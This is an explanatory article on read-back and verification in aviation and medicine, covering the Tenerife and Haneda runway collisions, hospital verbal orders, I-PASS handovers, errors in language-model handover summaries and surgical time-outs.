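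A restatement could still have failed. If "we will hold short" became a required phrase, a hurried crew might recite it without thinking. A pilot can also describe the crew's actions in words that fit both interpretations, as happened at Tenerife on 27 March 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided and 583 people died.

At Tenerife, a KLM crew were at the end of a foggy runway while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it. The controller gave the KLM crew their route after takeoff, but not permission to take off. The first officer read back the route and added, "we are now at takeoff". The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, but the captain had already begun to accelerate. The controller answered "OK" and, after a pause, told the crew to stand by for takeoff. The Pan Am crew transmitted at the same time as that instruction, and the interference obscured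 everything after "OK" in the KLM cockpit. On its own, "OK" could mean either that the controller accepted the takeoff or that he knew they were waiting.

The KLM first officer did more than repeat the clearance, but his words could describe either an aircraft standing still or one taking off. "We will hold short of runway 34 Right" is better because it would be false if the crew were about to enter the runway. After Tenerife, aviation authorities restricted the word "takeoff" on the radio to the takeoff clearance itself, and crews and controllers otherwise say "departure".

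### Seventy-four seconds on the runway

The Coast Guard aircraft crossed the holding line at 17:46:13. It lined up at 17:46:46 and stood on the centreline for about 40 seconds until the A350 hit it at 17:47:27. In the 74 seconds between the crossing and the collision, or just before, several other checks could have revealed the error.

The two pilots could have discussed the instruction. After repeating "C5", the captain said "No problem" and the first officer agreed, but neither mentioned the runway. They were running late, and the captain was thinking about how the crew would get home that night. Under the Coast Guard's training manual, both pilots should call out a safety check to each side before entering a runway. They had made these calls and mentioned the final approach at the two runways they crossed earlier. The captain said they also looked both ways at 34 Right, but the published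 transcript contains no such call. The Japan Transport Safety Board thinks they may not have confirmed with each other that the approach was clear.

Judging by its height and speed, the A350 was then four to five kilometres away on a clear night. Seeing its lights might have made the crew ask whether they had permission, though it would not have proved that they lacked it, because controllers sometimes line up an aircraft ahead of an arrival. Thirteen seconds after they crossed the line, a radio operator at their base began asking them about a later stop on their trip. The Coast Guard's Haneda station had no sterile cockpit rule forbidding distractions such as unnecessary conversation during critical phases of a flight.

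A stop bar, a row of red lights across the taxiway, could have acted as a precondition gate, since the controller has to switch it off before an aircraft may pass. The stop bars on this runway were out of service during work on their control system, which the board lists as a possible factor. But they would probably have been off that evening anyway, because Haneda's rules allowed controllers to use them when visibility was 600 metres or less, or when they expected it to fall, and visibility was at least 10 km.

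The controllers' runway-occupancy display detected the conflict. Seven seconds after the aircraft crossed the line, the display turned the runway yellow as a warning, which stayed on until after the collision. None of the three controllers whose accounts the board gives remembered seeing it. The display made no sound, the tower had no rules for responding to it, and the controllers had received no formal training on it. They all distrusted it because it gave warnings when no two aircraft were using the runway at once. Chitose, an airport in northern Japan where the defence ministry runs the tower, had used a similar system with three levels of audible alarm since 2013.

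When the aircraft entered the runway, the tower controller was checking a screen before answering another controller, who had just asked to reduce the spacing between later arrivals. The Japan Transport Safety Board points out that Haneda also had a controller whose job was to monitor aircraft movements, but that this controller normally watched a different runway.

A departure coordinator at the airport's radar facility saw on a screen that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway, and wondered whether the A350 would abandon its landing. About 15 seconds before the collision, the coordinator asked the tower what was happening with the A350. The tower controller looked at the A350, saw a normal approach and did not understand the question. Asking about the Coast Guard aircraft might have drawn the controller's attention to the runway, but the A350 was by then only about 100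 feet up, so its crew would have needed a warning almost at once.

None of the three pilots in the A350's cockpit saw the other aircraft until just before impact. There was no moon, and the aircraft's lights visible from behind were all white, like the lights set into the runway around it. A trainee was flying, the captain was supervising, and both were using head-up displays, which project flight data onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. Their landing clearance also gave them reason to expect an empty runway.

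Investigators tested how visible the aircraft had been by putting one of the same type on a runway at Chubu airport on a moonless night in March 2025 and photographing it from a small plane and a helicopter. They also tried red lights and a position away from the centreline. The Japan Transport Safety Board was still analysing the results in December 2025.

### Clearer words and independent checks

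After the collision, Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, temporarily stopped controllers throughout the country from telling crews their place in the departure order, such as "number one." The ministry announced in *航空機の離陸順序（No.1、No.2等）に関する情報提供を再開します* (2024) that controllers would resume the practice on 8 August 2024, with new guidance for them and for pilots. A review committee had found that the information helps pilots understand what other aircraft are doing.

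The ban removed an ambiguous phrase, but it might not have prevented this collision. The captain also took the early turn at C5 as a sign of priority, and he could have done the same after hearing only "taxi to holding point C5".

Other measures aim to improve communication and concentration in the cockpit. In January 2024 the Coast Guard ordered its pilots to follow conversation rules that keep their attention on takeoff and landing, according to MLIT's table matching remedies to the investigators' findings, *運輸安全委員会による経過報告との対応表*. Since 1 December 2025 all pilots, including private ones, have had to train in crew communication, according to the ministry's progress list, *羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会 中間取りまとめで提言された対策の進捗状況一覧*. The ministry also reminded pilots in July 2024 to read back instructions and keep watch outside. The read-back reminder would not have helped at Haneda, where the crew did read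 back the instruction. Looking outside is an independent check, because pilots can see an approaching aircraft even if they have misunderstood the controller.

Several of the technical measures also do not depend on what anyone says on the radio. On 31 October 2024 the ministry added a warning sound to the runway-occupancy display. It then withdrew the controllers it had assigned after the accident to watch the radar full-time. It also plans to add a separate alarm for imminent danger. Sound makes a warning harder to miss, but controllers may still ignore it if false alarms remain common.

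The ministry also plans to install runway status lights at major airports. The December 2024 edition of MLIT's progress list says they work independently of controllers' instructions, so a crew who wrongly believed they had clearance could still see red lights at the runway entrance. The lights could have stopped the Coast Guard crew only if an arriving aircraft can trigger them from more than four kilometres away, since the A350 was still that far out.

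A warning in the landing aircraft's cockpit could help prevent a collision even after another aircraft has entered the runway. MLIT's *羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会 中間取りまとめの概要* (2024) describes one such system, SURF-A, which was then under development in the United States and elsewhere. SURF-A detects an aircraft on the runway and alerts the pilots on a display and by voice. At Haneda, the A350's crew could have abandoned their landing during most of the 40 seconds that the Coast Guard aircraft stood on the runway ahead of them.

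## Hospital orders and test results given by voice

A nurse who takes an order by telephone is supposed to write it down and then read the note back to the prescriber, whereas a pilot often reads a clearance back from memory. The prescriber confirms or corrects the order. The same procedure applies to critical test results, which are so far from normal that the patient may be in danger without prompt treatment. The laboratory telephones the ward, and whoever answers writes the result down and reads it back to the caller.

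### Why the note comes first

Several people may act on a spoken order after the call has ended. The pharmacist who prepares the drug and the nurse who gives the second dose on the next shift both go by what the first nurse wrote down. If she repeats the order to the prescriber from memory, he or she can check only what she heard, and she may still write 50 after correctly saying "fifteen". Reading the order back from the note lets the prescriber check the number that everyone else will use.

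Suppose nurses mishear 20 of 1,000 orders and hear another 10 correctly but write them down wrong (invented figures). Repeating the orders from memory can reveal at most the 20 misheard ones, while reading them back from the written note can reveal all 30 errors.

The procedure also requires the nurse to write the order down before acting on it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who gave a patient guaifenesin with codeine on a spoken order without writing it down. She then found that the physician had written a different codeine medicine, Phenergan VC, in the chart. The advisory recommends writing directly on the order sheet, because copying from scrap paper adds another chance for error.

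Reading from the note works less well for drug names that sound alike. In another Pennsylvania case, a nurse heard an order for 0.1 mg of clonidine, a blood pressure drug, as Klonopin, a drug for seizures and panic attacks. If she had read "Klonopin" back over a poor line, the prescriber might easily have heard "clonidine". Spelling the name would have distinguished the two drugs. So would stating the drug's purpose, since most pairs of drugs whose names people confuse have different uses.

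The nurse who writes down a spoken order is the person least likely to misread it. If she writes "5.0 mg", she will read out "five", but a colleague who overlooks the decimal point will see 50. *Verbal Orders* (2012), a Patient Safety Solutions bulletin for hospital staff, advises against trailing zeroes.

### What American hospitals have to do

By 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, had made read-back one of its national patient safety goals. Until the end of 2025, its hospital standards required staff to record a spoken order or critical result and read it back before acting on it.

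That requirement ended on 1 January 2026. The Joint Commission's *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) lists it as deleted, with a standard label meaning that a more direct requirement replaces it or that it has moved into guidance. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025), a webinar for hospitals, names three requirements on spoken orders for 2026:

- The hospital keeps spoken medication orders to a minimum.
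- Only authorised staff accept and record spoken orders.
- The responsible practitioner dates, times and authenticates every order.

None of them mentions reading back. The goal on critical results in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) does not mention it either. That goal covers which results count as critical, who reports them to whom, and how quickly.

The change was part of a much larger cut, in which the Joint Commission (2025) eliminated 48% of the hospital requirements that it had tied to federal regulations. It probably did not mean to let hospitals stop reading back. In the webinar, it told them that its expectations had not changed and that the details of some deleted requirements would move to the guide its inspectors use.

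Federal inspectors also look for read-back. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance programme, expects a hospital's policy on spoken orders to include a "read-back and verification process". CMS revised its inspection manual in March 2026, but *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) presents the changes as technical, so the expectation probably still applies. An American hospital that dropped read-back would still risk trouble with inspectors, even though the accreditation standards no longer mention it explicitly.

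### Errors caught on the laboratory telephone

A misheard test result can do as much harm as a misheard order. One patient in the Pennsylvania reports received 10 units of insulin because a colleague told the patient's nurse that the blood sugar was 353. It was actually 85, which is normal, and the insulin could have pushed it dangerously low.

Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, tested read-back at three American health care organisations. Laboratory staff asked everyone they telephoned with a critical result to repeat the message. In 822 calls they found and corrected 29 errors, or 3.5%. Physicians had the highest error rate of any group, about 6% (six errors in 95 calls), but six errors are too few to show that physicians are more error-prone than nurses.

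Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about 175 minutes over 822 calls. That is six minutes for each of the 29 errors corrected, which seems like little time to spend when a result may decide whether a patient receives insulin or potassium within the hour. Some of the errors would surely have done no harm, though, and the laboratories did not investigate what would have happened without the corrections.

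Doctors at the chemical pathology laboratory of Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town did a similar count in April 2008. They telephoned 472 critical results and asked the recipient to repeat the patient's name, the folder number and the result. They logged 51 errors, or 10.8%. In 33 of these, the recipient got the folder number wrong or left it out. Three errors concerned the name, and the remaining 15, about 3% of calls, concerned the test result.

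If errors in folder numbers are excluded, the Tygerberg error rate falls to 3.8%, close to the American figure. As with pilots' read-backs, the rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as an error. A missing folder number matters less than a wrong potassium value if the ward has only one patient of that name, but if there are two, the result can end up in the wrong chart.

Both counts probably miss some errors, because they include only the mistakes that callers noticed. If laboratory callers missed 40% of wrong read-backs, as the approach controllers in Cardosi's study did, the 822 American calls would have contained about 48 errors rather than 29, and 19 would have gone uncorrected.

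### Reading orders back on ward rounds

At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, senior doctors gave orders aloud during ward rounds and a junior doctor entered them into the computer. The team first checked 70 consecutive orders and found errors in 9.1%. Most were dosing errors that would not have affected the patient's safety, but in two cases the junior doctor had ordered the wrong drug. The team then had the junior doctor read each order back from the computer before leaving the patient's room. The next 75 orders they checked contained no errors.

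Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Since 9.1% of 70 is not a whole number, the first group must have contained six or seven faulty orders. If there were six, and read-back made no difference, all six would fall in the first group only about once in 90 tries. But the true error rate with read-back could still be as high as about 4%, because a rate that high could plausibly produce 75 orders without a mistake.

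Read-back may not be the only reason errors fell. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the junior doctors had usually entered orders some time after the discussion, and the new process had them do it in the patient's room. Entering an order straight away leaves less time to forget it, which would reduce errors even without read-back. However, the Pennsylvania advisory describes bedside entry as the hospital's usual practice, so it is unclear how much this changed. The doctors also knew that someone was checking their orders, so they may have taken more care.

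### Do people remember what they read back?

Reading information back might also help the listener remember it. Researchers explored this in a 2014 study with 88 simulations of a patient recovering from an operation. They gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about the patient, then staged a crisis that made them call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers used video recordings to note each time someone told the anaesthetist one of the facts, and whether the anaesthetist read it back, gave another spoken reply or said nothing.

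Anaesthetists who read an item back were 8.27 times more likely to know it than those who gave no spoken reply, and those who gave any other spoken reply were 3.16 times more likely. If these are odds ratios, as such figures usually are, the effect is smaller than it sounds. For example, if the anaesthetists knew half of the items they hadn't answered (odds of 1 to 1), they would have known 89% of the items they read back (8.27 to 1) and 76% of those they answered in another way (3.16 to 1).

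This does not prove that reading an item back made anaesthetists remember it, because they chose what to read back. An anaesthetist struggling with the patient's airway may not hear a nurse mention an allergy. He then doesn't know about the allergy because he didn't hear it, not because he failed to read it back. He is also more likely to read back a fact that strikes him as important, and he would probably remember that fact anyway. Some anaesthetists may also be more attentive than others, and so both read back more and remember more.

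Comparing read-back with other spoken replies removes part of this difficulty, since in both cases the anaesthetist at least noticed that someone had spoken. Read-back still does better, by a factor of about 2.6. But people can say "OK" without really listening, so attention could explain this gap too. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign some teams to use read-back and then compare what the anaesthetists in each group know.

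A nurse can use the pattern without knowing its cause. If the anaesthetist says nothing when she mentions the allergy, he is less likely to know about it, so she should repeat it.

### Are spoken orders the weak point?

Patient Safety Solutions reports that one of the few systematic studies, by West and colleagues in 1994, found fewer errors in spoken orders for children's medication than in written or computerised ones, although most people assume the opposite. Errors became more common as the orders became more complex, much as they do with long air traffic clearances.

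The bulletin suggests several reasons. Nobody has to decipher handwriting, and the nurse can ask questions while the doctor is still on the line. Doctors also tend to give simpler orders by voice, so part of the difference may come from the orders themselves rather than how they were given. Hospitals have since replaced many handwritten orders with electronic ones, so the comparison might come out differently now.

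West's study compared spoken orders with written ones, rather than spoken orders with and without read-back, so its finding is not evidence against read-back. The finding does weaken the argument that spoken orders are especially dangerous. A hospital that has doctors type orders instead of phoning them in removes mishearing, but it may also lose the conversation in which a nurse would have questioned a dose of 150 grams a day.

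Evidence that read-back improves patients' health is scarce. An article in the 2026 edition of StatPearls, an online medical reference, acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that closed-loop communication is useful in healthcare. It also claims that the technique reduces preventable errors, but much of the support for this claim comes from simulations. In simulated obstetric emergencies, teams that used closed-loop communication gave magnesium sooner to a woman having seizures. This finding has the same weakness as the anaesthetist study, because well-organised teams may both communicate better and work faster.

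StatPearls also warns that in an emergency with many people in the room, constant announcements and confirmations can overload the team and delay treatment. The laboratory studies could not show this problem because it hardly arises in a laboratory call, which involves two people and one message.

### When the read-back does not happen

Hospitals often fail to reach the right person by telephone. *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, by Harris, Leech and colleagues, found that in 49.5% of 301 cases the appropriate doctor did not read back a critical result within five minutes. The hospital had been calling the doctor who admitted the patient. When it began calling the doctor who had most recently written in the patient's record, the failure rate fell to 31.3% of 201 cases.

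The share of failures after 30 minutes did not change significantly, so the new procedure mainly saved time. Failure was more likely when staff had to make more calls. The 12.8 seconds that Barenfanger and colleagues measured therefore does not include the time spent finding the doctor, which may be longer.

A nurse or clerk can take the result instead of the physician, but someone must then pass it on. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes a hospital whose clinic staff had an hour to notify the physician after taking a critical value. The second conversation can go wrong in the same ways as the first, so it also needs a read-back.

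Some staff are reluctant to read back. Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, sent a questionnaire to 180 people who worked in and around the operating rooms at Denver Health, a public hospital, and received 92 replies. Of the respondents, 84% agreed that read-backs would significantly reduce communication errors, but 62% saw lack of time as a significant barrier and 48% cited reluctance among parts of the surgical team. Junior doctors were less willing than senior staff or nurses to attend a short training session.

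The survey measured opinions, and only half of the people invited took part, so the true level of reluctance may be higher. Prabhakar and colleagues also quote a surgeon, Eddie Hoover, who wrote in 2007 that getting surgeons to read back orders "will age you 10 years". At the time of the survey, the hospital used read-backs only for critical test results, but 65% of respondents thought the surgical staff were already using them appropriately.

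Read-back took only 12.8 seconds per call, but people give many instructions during an operation. If a team exchanged 100 instructions and spent that long on each, read-back would add about 21 minutes, which helps explain the complaints about time. Respondents also found it difficult to decide which messages needed a read-back. Teams could use the commit point to decide, reading back a request to inject a drug but not a request to adjust the lamp.

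Hospitals usually check compliance through paperwork, which is weak evidence that a read-back took place. *Standards on verbal orders rank high among common compliance problems*, a trade press article, describes a hospital where the nurse marks the chart "RBVO", for "read back a verbal order", and the physician signs it. An auditor can count these marks, but a busy nurse can write one without having read the order back.

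### A correct read-back of the wrong dose

Suppose a doctor on the telephone asks how much a small child weighs, and a nurse looks at the chart and says "twenty-six". The number is in pounds, but the doctor takes it as kilograms. The dose is 5 mg per kilogram, so the doctor orders "one hundred and thirty, one three zero" milligrams. The nurse writes 130 mg and reads it back, and the doctor confirms it.

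The child weighs 26 pounds, or 11.8 kg, and should receive 5 × 11.8 = 59 mg. The order is for more than twice that. As in the Zosyn case, the nurse and the doctor agree on an order that is wrong.

A precondition gate would catch the error. The ward could forbid the injection until the nurse has weighed the child in kilograms, multiplied the weight by the dose per kilogram and compared the result with the order. She would get 59 mg, see 130 mg on the order sheet and call the doctor back. She needs to know that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram to do this, so the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory recommends that every spoken order for a child include the dose per kilogram as well as the total.

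The nurse has to weigh the child herself, or at least check the unit. If she only divides 130 by 5, she gets 26, which matches the chart and seems to confirm the dose. The check would also miss a wrong dose per kilogram. If the doctor had said 10 mg per kilogram instead of 5, her multiplication would agree with his, and only a pharmacist or a reliable dosing table could reveal the mistake.

Reading back the dose also doesn't confirm which patient it is for. Patient Safety Solutions notes that nurses typically call about "Mrs. Jones in Room 712B", although hospitals require two proper identifiers, such as a full name and date of birth, before a procedure. If two patients are called Jones, the doctor may confirm the dose while thinking of the other one.

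Read-back also doesn't establish who is giving the order. The bulletin describes a teenager working at a hospital who answered pages meant for on-call doctors and issued orders for six patients. Staff did not notice at once because the orders were medically reasonable. He could have confirmed a read-back as easily as a doctor could. A nurse who doesn't recognise the caller can look up the doctor's number in the hospital directory and ring back, but in a survey published in 2012, only about 10% of smaller and community hospitals had any formal way to verify a caller's identity.

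## Handing over patients: restating the case in one's own words

When a hospital doctor goes off duty, a colleague takes over the patients in a conversation called a handover, or a handoff in the United States. While a telephone order concerns a single act, such as giving 59 mg of a drug, a handover covers each patient's condition and plan, and the incoming doctor will rely on it for decisions that neither doctor has foreseen. Evening handovers are especially risky. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the night doctor looks after more patients, does not know most of them and has less supervision from senior doctors.

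Reading a handover back word for word, as nurses do with orders, would take too long. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, timed handovers at 2.4 minutes per patient, which is about 350 words at ordinary speaking speed. A doctor taking over eleven patients would have to repeat almost 4,000 words. Even if she repeated them all perfectly, she might not know what her colleague thought was wrong with each patient.

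### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a handover method that American paediatricians began developing in 2009. Its name combines the initials of its five parts. In this invented example, a day doctor hands over a boy called Ben.

| Part | What it covers | What the doctors say about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher" who may get worse | "Ben is a watcher." |
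| Patient summary | Why the patient came in and what has happened since | "He's four. He's been vomiting for two days and his heart is racing. We gave him fluid through a drip this afternoon, and his heart rate went from 140 to 150." |
| Action list | Tasks for the next shift | "Check his heart rate and breathing every hour. He's having a heart scan at ten." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do then | "If his heart rate goes above 160, call the cardiologist." |
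| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the case and asks questions | "So he's dehydrated and needs more fluid than we thought. If he goes over 160, I'll give him some more and call the cardiologist." |

The day doctor stops her, because Ben must not have more fluid. He suspects that a virus has inflamed the boy's heart muscle and that the afternoon's fluid strained it. He didn't say so earlier because it seemed obvious to him. The night doctor heard every word correctly but thought they described a more common illness. If she had given more fluid at two in the morning, it might have collected in Ben's lungs, and she could not have removed it quickly.

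Her synthesis exposed the error because she said what she thought was wrong with Ben and what she would do about it. If she had instead said "watcher, hourly checks, scan at ten, cardiologist above 160", the day doctor would have agreed with all of it, because those words fitted both interpretations, as "number one" did at Haneda.

In the 2021 editorial *I-PASS handover system*, Shahian notes that ordinary handovers often include the first three parts in some form but have not traditionally included contingency plans or synthesis.

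### Contingency plans as predictions

A contingency plan tells the night doctor what to do if something happens. It can also serve as a predicted-versus-observed check, because it records in advance what would be surprising if the day doctor understood the case correctly. The day doctor expects Ben's heart rate to stay below 160 as long as Ben gets no more fluid. If it reaches 170 at one in the morning, the night doctor knows that something has changed. She is less likely to attribute it to a bad dream, and she doesn't have to work out whether 170 warrants a phone call.

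She cannot tell from the heart rate what has changed, though, because it would climb if Ben's heart were failing, but also if the day doctor were wrong and Ben really was dehydrated. The heart scan separates the two possibilities better. The day doctor could tell her which result would prove him wrong, and what to do about it, by saying, "If I'm right, the scan will show his heart pumping weakly. If it's normal, call me, because he may need fluid after all."

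Contingency plans also help because the synthesis comes so early. The doctors talk at seven in the evening, but the commit point for giving more fluid may come seven hours later, when the day doctor is asleep. However, a plan covers only the events he thought of, and a threshold set too low will wake the cardiologist unnecessarily. The nurse who measures Ben's heart rate also needs to know the threshold, and she may not if only the doctors took part in the handover.

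### Fewer errors in nine hospitals

The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from its developers, Starmer and colleagues, who introduced it on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada between January 2011 and May 2013. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. A research nurse at each hospital checked records, orders and incident reports, and collected reports from staff. Two physicians who did not know which period a case came from then decided whether it was an error and whether it had harmed the patient.

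| Events per 100 admissions | Before (5,516 admissions) | After (5,224 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm not due to error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, or about one fewer harmful event per 70 admissions. Handovers took no longer than before. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, hardly changed.

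The study had no control group, so the hospitals might have improved for other reasons. Harm not due to error stayed about the same, which is some evidence that the nurses had not become less thorough at finding problems, but they knew which period they were in. Errors in history-taking and physical examination fell from 43 to none. That drop seems too large for better conversations alone to explain, and may partly reflect a change in how people recorded errors.

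The improvement was also uneven. If each hospital had kept its earlier error rate, the second period would have had about 1,260 errors instead of 981. Two hospitals, which had started with by far the highest rates, account for two-thirds of that difference. A hospital that has had an unusually bad six months will often do better in the next six even without any intervention. At three of the nine hospitals errors did not fall significantly, although handovers had improved at all of them.

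### No change in Argentina

A randomised trial of a handoff programme in Argentina found no reduction in harm. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, studied six children's intensive care units in five hospitals from July 2018 to May 2019. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit begins without the programme and the researchers draw lots to decide when each one starts it. During the changeover, some units are using the programme while others are still waiting, so the researchers can separate its effect from a general trend better than in a before-and-after study.

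Doctors receiving patients gave a synthesis in 1.3% of handovers before the programme and 87.6% afterwards, the largest improvement in any spoken part of the handover. Yet preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 patient-days. Staff didn't notice a benefit either. Before the programme, 41.5% agreed that important information often got lost at shift changes, and afterwards 44.8% did.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its estimate is compatible with anything from a 26% fall in preventable harm to a 34% rise. Jorro-Barón and colleagues had planned for a fall from 12% to 4.5%, a much bigger effect than the American study found, and then had fewer admissions than expected. Some units had used I-PASS for only four months when the trial ended.

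Shahian suggests other reasons for the difference. Intensive care units are unusually careful, so good work in other aspects of care may make up for poor handovers. But these units had a preventable injury about every 17 patient-days, so there was plenty of room for improvement. He also thinks units still waiting for the programme may have begun improving their handovers because they knew about the trial. That can't apply to the synthesis, because hardly anyone gave one before the programme started.

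He argues more convincingly that the Argentine study used a less sensitive test of whether doctors understood each other. Its reviewers searched the records of discharged patients for injuries, while nurses in the American study looked for errors as they happened, including the many that did no harm.

The kinds of harm probably mattered too. Infections caught in hospital were the largest group in Argentina, at about 21 per 1,000 patient-days before the programme, compared with only 1.6 for harm from diagnostic errors. In the American study, diagnostic errors fell but infections did not. Understanding a case better may well help a doctor reach the right diagnosis sooner, but it won't necessarily help her prevent an infection from a catheter.

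Shahian calls the evidence for I-PASS "overwhelming" and argues that randomised trials are a poor way to study changes in how people work together. Trials can miss real benefits because serious harm has many causes. But he also notes that most hospitals are always running several safety projects at once. A before-and-after study can therefore attribute one project's benefits to another.

### Does the synthesis itself help?

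In *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research since 2013 and concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Nearly all the evidence came from its developers, and neither of the two randomised trials of I-PASS found a significant effect on patients' health. The reviewers first rated the certainty as low because of the study designs, then raised it partly because similar methods had worked in fields such as air travel, so their rating is not fully independent of the evidence from aviation.

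None of these studies measures the effect of the receiver's synthesis on its own. The American hospitals introduced I-PASS together with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, and Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which elements mattered most. The Argentine programme had ten elements, but its results suggest that adding a synthesis to nearly every handover is not enough to reduce harm greatly, at least in intensive care.

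A German trial in the 2025 review tested a smaller package. Doctors in seven intensive care wards used a tablet checklist that included a read-back. In the control periods, they used the same tablets with an unrelated checklist on topics such as insurance and vaccinations. Among 1,038 patients, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions. The doctors had received only brief instructions. The read-back was also one of seven checklist items, so this trial doesn't isolate the read-back's effect either.

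Recent audits show that doctors can learn the method, but they do not show that it protects patients. At a hospital in Dongola, Sudan, doctors stated how ill the patient was in 21.6% of the first 37 handovers auditors observed. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* (2025) reports clear improvement after training. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026) found better adherence to every part of I-PASS at a Sudanese teaching hospital.

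Doctors do not always keep giving the synthesis once a programme is in place. At an American children's programme that already used I-PASS, receivers gave a synthesis in 25% of handovers before retraining and 37% after, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (2020). The Argentine figure of 87.6% comes from observed handovers, so the everyday rate there may have been lower.

Studies have also used the wrong measures to judge a synthesis. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, point out that studies usually judge handover methods by later errors instead of by what the receiver understood. The American and Argentine studies did record whether the receiver gave a synthesis, but counted it only if it needed little or no correction. The night doctor's synthesis about Ben was the most useful thing anyone said, but it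 might have counted as a failure under that rule.

A trial in eight American intensive care units came closer to measuring understanding. Shahian reports that clinicians felt poorly prepared after 10.2% of handovers before I-PASS and 7.2% afterwards. But people often feel confident when they have misunderstood something, and the night doctor would have felt well prepared to look after a dehydrated child. A better study would train all its teams in I-PASS, randomly assign half of them to leave out the synthesis, and then ask every incoming doctor what is wrong with each patient and what would change the plan. Researchers could also count the misunderstandings that day doctors correct when they hear the synthesis, much as laboratories counted wrong read-backs of test results.

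### When software writes the handover

At three hospitals in Taiwan, a language model now drafts handover notes by summarising the patient's records, and the outgoing nurse reviews the draft, corrects it and clicks "Confirm". *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. The hospitals instruct the model to use only the records it receives and not to add values or inferences of its own.

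The outgoing nurse's review resembles a hear-back, since she compares someone else's account of the patient with what she knows. The review checks the note, but it cannot show whether the incoming nurse has understood it, so the incoming nurse would still have to restate the case herself.

The errors researchers have found in machine-written summaries are often plausible, which makes them hard for a newcomer to spot. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026) reports that a model summarising calls about heart attack patients sometimes recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A doctor who believed such a note might withhold a drug the patient still needed. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025)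 describes a summary that presented the interim plan from a shift change as the final one. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), physicians reported missing information more often than invented information, but one summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate".

Error rates from older models are a poor guide to current ones. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, found an error rate of 9.6% in machine-written notes and 2.0% in doctors' notes, but they used a small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Bishop and colleagues tested two models on reports from a simulated hospital task. With GPT-4.1 mini, misinformation typically accounted for 37% of the effort that a report's flaws would require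 of its reader. With the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the typical figure was zero, although some reports still contained false statements.

Neither study tested a receiver. Hartman's team had three emergency physicians score the notes, and Bishop's team estimated how much searching a report would save an imaginary successor. So we don't know from these studies whether a synthesis would catch a model's mistakes. If a note wrongly says that a drug has been given, the incoming doctor will probably repeat the error. She can learn that the drug is still in its syringe only if she gives her synthesis to the colleague who treated the patient, and he listens.

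## Checks before a surgeon cuts

An incision is a commit point that everyone in the operating room can anticipate. Just before it, surgical teams pause for a time-out to confirm aloud the patient's identity, the operation and its site on the body. During gallbladder removal, surgeons should also complete another check, the critical view of safety, before they clip or cut any duct.

The time-out and the critical view are both conditions to meet before cutting. A time-out can stop a team from operating on the wrong knee or the wrong person. The critical view is meant to prevent an error that a time-out can't catch, which is mistaking one duct for another in the right organ of the right patient.

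### What happens in a time-out

The World Health Organization (WHO) made the time-out part of a 19-item surgical safety checklist. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, list its steps. Before the anaesthetic, staff check that the patient has confirmed their own name, the operation, the site and their consent. The time-out follows immediately before the incision:

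1. Everyone in the room gives their name and role.
2. The team confirms the patient's identity, the site and the procedure.
3. The surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient is likely to lose.
4. The anaesthetist raises any concerns about this patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and the equipment is ready.
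5. The team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, or doesn't need them.
6. The team confirms that the right patient's scans are on display.

The team can also check the surgeon's forecast in step 3 against what happens during the operation. If the surgeon expected the patient to lose 200 ml of blood and the patient has lost a litre, the nurses and the anaesthetist can tell that something is wrong.

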